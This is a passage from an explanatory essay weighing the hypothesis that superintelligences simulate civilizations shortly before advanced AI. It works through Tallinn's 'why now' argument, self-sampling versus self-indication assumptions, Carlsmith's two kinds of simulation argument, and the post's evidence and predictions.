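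Such a simulator also has a reason to keep its distribution close to the real one, because its forecast would be worthless if it simulated mostly species that physics would never produce. But it could get many details wrong, such as the shape of a coastline or the names of the people who build the AI, without harming the forecast. Each such mistake widens the distribution, which would make it easier for an observer who knew enough physics to tell that their world was simulated.

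## Is living shortly before advanced AI evidence for the proposal?

One can also argue for transition simulations from our place in history, which they would explain. Tallinn's 2012 talk was called *Why Now?* because it starts from the surprise of being alive when superintelligence may be close.

### The "why now" argument

Tallinn compares living in the 21st century to winning a lottery at long odds, because the era after superintelligence should last at least a trillion trillion times as long as the era before it. Someone who wins at odds of one in ten should be glad, but someone who wins at odds of one in 10^60 should suspect that they have misunderstood the rules.

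Tallinn also borrows an observation about traffic from Bostrom. Drivers usually find themselves in the slow lane because more cars are in it, and similarly you should expect to have the most common kind of experience. If superintelligences run many simulations of the years before superintelligence, living in those years is common and therefore unsurprising. Miller and Turchin repeat the argument in their letter and call our timing "suspiciously convenient".

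Tallinn admits that an infinite universe poses a problem for the argument, because every lane might then contain infinitely many experiences, and no lane would be more crowded than another. Tallinn replies that we lose lotteries more often than we win them, so frequency must matter even in an infinite universe.

In Bayesian terms, let T be the hypothesis that superintelligences run many transition simulations, O the hypothesis that they run none, and D the fact that you seem to live before AGI. Then

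P(T | D) / P(O | D) = P(T) / P(O) × P(D | T) / P(D | O)

The last fraction measures how strongly the date you find yourself at favours the simulations. Calculating it requires a rule for how likely anyone is to find themselves at a given date. Tallinn's highway example uses something like the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the actual observers in a group called your reference class.

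Suppose that 100 billion people really live before AGI and 10^20 minds live after it, of which 10 trillion are humans. If T is true, there are also 10^15 simulated people who seem to live before AGI.

| Reference class | Chance of seeming to live before AGI if O is true | Chance if T is true | Factor in favour of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| All minds | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Humans, real or simulated | 1% | 99% | 100 |
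| People who seem to live before AGI | 100% | 100% | 1 |

If the reference class is all minds, someone who began by thinking T a thousand times less likely than O should end up thinking it ten times more likely, but with the narrowest class their odds should not change. In the doctoral thesis *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) calls SSA's reference class "problematically mysterious", and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

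Even with the widest class, D supports some other hypotheses more than it supports T. If humanity dies out and no minds follow, everyone lives before AGI, so D is certain, and 100,000 times as likely as under T. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which infers from our early position that humanity has a short future. The same holds if a paperclip maximizer replaces us and fills its galaxies with machinery that has no experiences. *Our Reality* predicts that such AIs are common, but if they create few minds, our date is not very surprising even without simulations.

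Living when we do may also be far less surprising than a one-in-10^60 lottery win. About 8 per cent of the 100 billion people who have ever lived are alive today. If AGI arrives in their lifetimes, and you compare yourself only with people who live before AGI, belonging to the last generation before it is about as surprising as winning Tallinn's one-in-ten lottery.

### Counting only people like you

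The main alternative to SSA is the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives more weight to possible worlds in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain. In the example, T has about 10,000 times as many people who seem to live before AGI as O does, so SIA multiplies T's odds by the same factor. Extinction gets no boost, because it leaves the number of people before AGI unchanged. But T would get the same boost if nobody lived after AGI, so the rarity of our era isn't what favors T under SIA.

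A 2012 LessWrong analysis of Tallinn's model works out what SIA implies for the tree search. Let N be the number of agents who can't tell their situation from yours, and X anything else you want to know about the world. SIA replaces the ordinary probability P with

P_SIA(N = n and X = x) = n × P(N = n and X = x) / E(N)

where E(N) is the average value of N and makes the probabilities add up to one. So SIA doesn't favour large populations as such. Suppose you don't know whether your planet has rings, and life evolves on ringed and ringless planets independently. SIA then favours life being common on both. Once you look up and see rings, it still favours plenty of life on ringed planets, but your estimate for the others goes back to what it was before.

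If you already know N, the factor n cancels and SIA changes nothing. The analysis gives an example in which the population was 3 in the past, has since risen by one, fallen by one or stayed the same with equal probability, and will change once more in the same way. SIA makes a present population of 4 twice as likely as one of 2. But if you know that the present population is 4, future populations of 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely with or without SIA.

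Tallinn's tree raises a similar problem. If we ask where most simulated people are, the answer is the last stage. But we already know roughly what our stage looks like, and want to know whether it is the last. The analysis compares five worlds:

- W1 is Tallinn's tree, with eight civilizations at our stage, which is the last before superintelligence.
- W2 is the same tree with one more stage after ours.
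- W3 has the shape of W2 but only as many civilizations in total as W1, so fewer are at our stage.
- W4 doesn't branch, and has as many civilizations at our stage as W1.
- W5 doesn't branch, and has as many civilizations in total as W1.

In a numerical example, W1 doubles at each of four stages, and a civilization counts once for every stage it goes through.

| World | At our stage | In total | SIA's weight relative to W1 |
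|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 8 | 15 | 1 |
| W2 | 8 | 31 | 1 |
| W3 | 3.9 | 15 | 0.48 |
| W4 | 8 | 32 | 1 |
| W5 | 3.75 | 15 | 0.47 |

SIA lowers the probability of W3 and W5 but doesn't change the relative probabilities of W1, W2 and W4. So it doesn't help us determine whether we are at the end of a tree, one stage from the end, or in a history that never branches. W4 might contain no simulations, since SIA gives eight real civilizations the same weight as eight simulated ones.

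Anyone who thinks W1 is the most likely must therefore have given it the highest prior probability. The analysis suggests a prior that assigns lower probability to more populous worlds, which counts against W2 and W4. If the prior is inversely proportional to total population, W1 ends up with 34 per cent and the others with about 16 or 17 per cent each. But dividing by total population turns SIA back into SSA with all the civilizations in the tree as the reference class, so choosing this prior amounts to choosing that reference class.

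A superintelligence might simulate only the people closest to the end and use statistics for everything earlier. It would then contain many people like us but have a small total population. The author thinks we have to give this possibility a very low prior, or it will outweigh the other possible worlds. That is awkward, since a superintelligence that wanted to save computing power would have good reason to work this way. One that simulated only humans, and no aliens, would also get a large boost in probability. At the extreme, SIA favours a superintelligence that does nothing but simulate you. If it makes 10^20 copies of you, SIA multiplies the odds of its existence by 10^20, and a prior of one in a trillion is far too high to cancel that.

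Carlsmith prefers SIA to SSA but runs into the same difficulty. Shulman and Xu (2021) argue that SIA strongly favours the hypothesis that we are in a simulation run by a powerful civilization that devotes great resources to simulating people at our stage. Carlsmith replies that SIA is unlikely to favour such worlds most, since it would give more weight to a civilization obsessed with simulating this exact moment of your life. SIA also seems to imply with certainty that the universe is infinite, and there is no agreed way to tell which of two infinite worlds contains more people like you. Carlsmith therefore advises caution in applying SIA to the real world.

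### Have we already used this evidence?

Some critics think the argument counts the same evidence twice. One forum commenter argued that we use millions of bits of observations about being human in a technological society to predict a future with vast numbers of minds, so we can't then be surprised by the "pathetic few dozen bits" of improbability that we aren't among those minds. (Thirty bits is the improbability of 30 coin tosses all landing heads, about one in a billion.)

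The critic has in effect chosen the narrowest reference class. Every hypothesis we still take seriously contains somebody who sees what we see, and the critic refuses to penalise those that also contain many other minds. This is a reasonable position, but your location can still be evidence. Suppose ten people wake up in separate rooms. If a fair coin landed heads, one room is red, and if it landed tails, nine are. If you wake up in a red room, you should think tails nine times as likely as heads. The disagreement is about cases in which the hypotheses contain different numbers of people, and Tallinn's argument depends on such a case.

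Another commenter argued that somebody has to live just before AGI if it is ever built, just as somebody has to be the world chess champion, even though the champion might think this wildly improbable and suspect a dream. The commenter imagines one person who is reborn in every generation, living 10,000 lives in the Stone Age and then one at the turning point of history. The person would wonder about being at a turning point only in that last life, which they were bound to reach.

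The champion comparison is a good answer to the argument from rarity, but not to the argument from numbers. If a thousand deluded people sincerely believe they are the champion, and the real champion can't distinguish their own evidence from that of the others, the champion should have doubts because of those thousand people, however many ordinary players there are. Likewise, people who seem to live before AGI should worry about how many simulated people share that impression.

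### Carlsmith's two kinds of argument

Carlsmith classifies simulation arguments by what they have to assume. A Type 1 argument, which is how Carlsmith reads Bostrom's, starts from scientific claims considered very likely, such as estimates of how many operations it takes to run a brain and how many a planet-sized computer could perform. Bostrom's three alternatives are then derived from those claims.

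One of Carlsmith's two objections to this argument is that it is selectively sceptical. In the kind of simulation Bostrom describes, the simulators fake the stars, so anyone inside is mistaken about them. But our evidence that the stars are real is at least as good as our evidence about planet-sized computers, so it is hard to see why we should doubt the stars and still believe in the computers.

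The other problem is that the argument undermines itself. It depends on how much computing power the simulators have, but if we are in a simulation, we have never seen their world. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* also raises this problem, noting that our confidence in the relevant physics comes from observing what may be a simulated reality. The philosopher David Chalmers has replied that if our evidence about computing power is misleading, the most likely reason is that we are in a simulation. Carlsmith isn't sure that this is the most likely reason.

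A Type 2 argument only rules out believing both that almost everyone who seems to live early in their civilization's history is simulated and that you are not. It includes no claim about computers. If there are 999,999 simulated people of this kind for each real one, you can give yourself only a one in a million chance of being real. So if you think there is a 20 per cent chance that the world is like that, you can put at most a one in 5 million chance on the world being like that and you being real.

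This requires that nothing else you know indicates whether you are simulated. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible, because a particular set of books is no more likely to appear on a real 21st-century bookshelf than on a simulated one. In support, Carlsmith imagines a scientist who is about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with exactly the scientist's present experiences. The scientist can hardly be sure of being the original. If the machine were slightly faulty, so that the simulated people saw different random specks of light, it would be odd for the scientist to become confident again.

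Carlsmith prefers Type 2 because it doesn't depend on disputed claims about a world we may never have seen, but it gives less guidance. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that most people like them are simulated, but almost no chance that they are simulated themselves, has to change one of these estimates. They could raise the second to 20 per cent or lower the first to almost nothing. Carlsmith doesn't know which is right.

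Thomas (2021) argues that we are almost certainly simulated. Suppose you think that, if you are real, a world with no simulations is 99 times as likely as one with a billion simulated people for each real person. By this argument, you are a billion times as likely to be simulated as to be a real person in the second kind of world, which leaves less than one chance in 10 million that you are real. Carlsmith replies that you can abandon the 99-to-1 ratio and decide instead that, if you are real, there are almost certainly no such simulations.

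Type 2 arguments may apply to the transition proposal even though its simulators mostly study other species. Carlsmith imagines a human government that commits to running a billion simulations of squid people who seem to live early in their history, and none of humans. Carlsmith's best guess is that you would still have reason to suspect you are simulated, although you aren't a squid. Before you knew your species, it was just as likely that lions would simulate humans who expected to simulate squids. If this is right, a superintelligence descended from us would give us reason to suspect that we are simulated even if it simulated only aliens.

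Our date matters to this argument only because it is one of the things we would share with the simulated people. The argument does not depend on how surprising it is to live before AGI, and it still needs independent reasons to think that many of these simulated people exist.

### Choosing for every copy

Some writers reject the question of which copy you are. In Tallinn's example, Fred spends a night in a sleep laboratory, where scientists secretly duplicate him and his room, then merge the copies the following night. Tallinn thinks it is absurd for Fred to ask during the day whether he is in the left room or the right one, because he is in both.

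The LessWrong writer who drew up the 2025 list of motives took a similar view in 2010. On this view, you should consider yourself to be all of your copies and choose for all of them at once, rather than assign probabilities to being the real person or a simulated one. You should give more weight to the copies whose actions have the consequences you care about most. A commenter on *Our Reality* argues for this on the grounds that probabilities belong to possible worlds, and a world that contains a thousand copies of you is still one world. The copies act together to shape that world, so you shouldn't count it a thousand times.

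Suppose there is one real civilization and 10,000 exact copies of it in simulations. A safety measure takes 1 unit of value from each civilization and saves a million units in base reality. Someone who chooses for all 10,001 civilizations adopts the measure because they give up 10,001 units in total to save a million. Someone who chooses for a single civilization, with a 1/10,001 chance that it is the real one, also adopts the measure because it saves about 100 units in expectation and takes only 1.

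The two approaches differ more over evidence. If having many copies doesn't make a world more probable, the simulated people in T don't make T more probable. Your belief in transition simulations would then depend on how plausible you found the motives and the technology, and when you live would not be further evidence. The 2012 analysis also takes the view that only decisions matter in such problems, but calls this a minority position.

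Another commenter on *Our Reality* objected that if aliens are simulating merely possible species, we may have no copy in base reality to choose for. Our decisions would then matter only through their effect on what the simulators concluded about us, and the commenter wasn't sure what we should want them to conclude.

### The rest of the 2025 post's evidence

*Our Reality* lists many other observations that its thesis would explain. Most of them don't support the thesis, because they are no more likely under it than under rival hypotheses.

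| Observation | Why a simulator would produce it | Why it is expected anyway |
|---|---|---|
| We see no aliens | Only species that aliens don't constrain are worth simulating | Life may be rare, or aliens who expand fast may arrive soon after they become visible |
| We are early in the universe's history | Early AIs will hold the most territory, so they matter most | Later on, other civilizations may have taken the habitable planets |
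| Many people suffer | A paperclip maximizer doesn't care | Evolution doesn't prevent suffering |
| We are racing to build dangerous AI | Wiser species need fewer simulations | Companies and governments compete |
| Most people think the world is real | The simulator needs its subjects to have the same beliefs as real people | They may be right |

Hanson's model of grabby aliens explains the first two observations without a simulation. As the post argues, suffering counts against simulators with ordinary human morals and against simulations run for some kinds of entertainment. So does history's lack of a satisfying plot. But neither is evidence that we are in a simulation rather than the real world. Even the case for an indifferent simulator is weak, since commenters pointed out that a kinder one might fake most of the suffering or make up for it afterwards.

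The post's treatment of physics is less careful. It treats the complexity of the world as evidence for the proposal, because the simulator needs an accurate model of reality, but it also treats the simplicity of the laws of physics as evidence, because simple laws take less computation. It acknowledges that these two points conflict. If simple laws are evidence for a simulation, complicated ones would have been evidence against it. One commenter considers physics the main evidence against the proposal, because a simulation built to find out what AI a species creates should have laws suited to that purpose, and ours seem to require a vast amount of computation that has nothing to do with AI.

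Even taken together, the five observations in the table are weak evidence for the thesis. If each were 10 per cent more likely if the thesis is true than if it is false, and they were independent, together they would multiply its odds by about 1.6. The people who devised the thesis also already knew all of these facts, so its fit with them is unsurprising.

### What it predicts

The post's main prediction is that the simulation will end or reset once humans lose control to a superintelligence or make sure they never build one. People inside the simulation could observe this prediction failing but not coming true. Suppose you think there is a 90 per cent chance that you are in a transition simulation, and a 5 per cent chance that such a simulation would still be running a year after superintelligence arrives. If you are still here by then, the chance that you are in one should fall to about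 31 per cent.

Harris suggests another test. A civilization that knows it has run simulations full of conscious beings has evidence against being in a simulation that prevents this, though not against being in one that allows it. Transition simulations would normally stop before their inhabitants could run any such simulations. So if our descendants run them, they will have good evidence that they are not in a transition simulation.

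The prediction that people who build AI will notice fewer glitches than people who work for charities is testable in principle. But reports of glitches also depend on how superstitious people are and how much they discuss simulations, which could differ between the two groups for reasons unrelated to being simulated. According to the post, the possibility of being simulated might influence people who work on AI, because it might influence their counterparts in base reality. That prediction can't help distinguish a simulation from base reality, since people would behave the same way in both.

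### Why Robert Miles doesn't take it very seriously

In the thread, one of the post's authors asked Miles why he didn't take the idea seriously if he accepted that we are probably in a simulation and seem on track to build a paperclip maximizer. Miles called the idea "a big pile of assumptions" and said he doesn't much trust anthropic reasoning, which SSA and SIA try to make precise, because it is so confusing. He also thought the simulation would be most useful if it had the same physics as base reality, in which case we should act much the same whether or not we are in it.

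The post lists four assumptions: that we are likely to build a paperclip maximizer, that humans are a fairly typical technological species, that such AIs will devote significant resources to predicting others, and that we are most likely to be in whichever kind of simulation contains the most people like us. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 24 per cent. That is too high to ignore, but Miles's distrust applies especially to the last assumption, the one on which SSA, SIA and those who refuse to count copies disagree.

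His other reason is about how to act, and Tallinn largely agrees with it. If the simulators run a simulation because they care about its results, our choices affect their world through those results. And if some of our copies are in base reality, their actions there have consequences that no simulator will undo. Tallinn quotes Michael Vassar's remark that if you think you are Napoleon, you should act like him, even though most people who think so are in mental institutions, because your actions matter a great deal if you are right. This reasoning works well for someone who cares mostly about the distant future. Tomasik's argument implies that it works less well for someone who cares as much about relieving suffering now.
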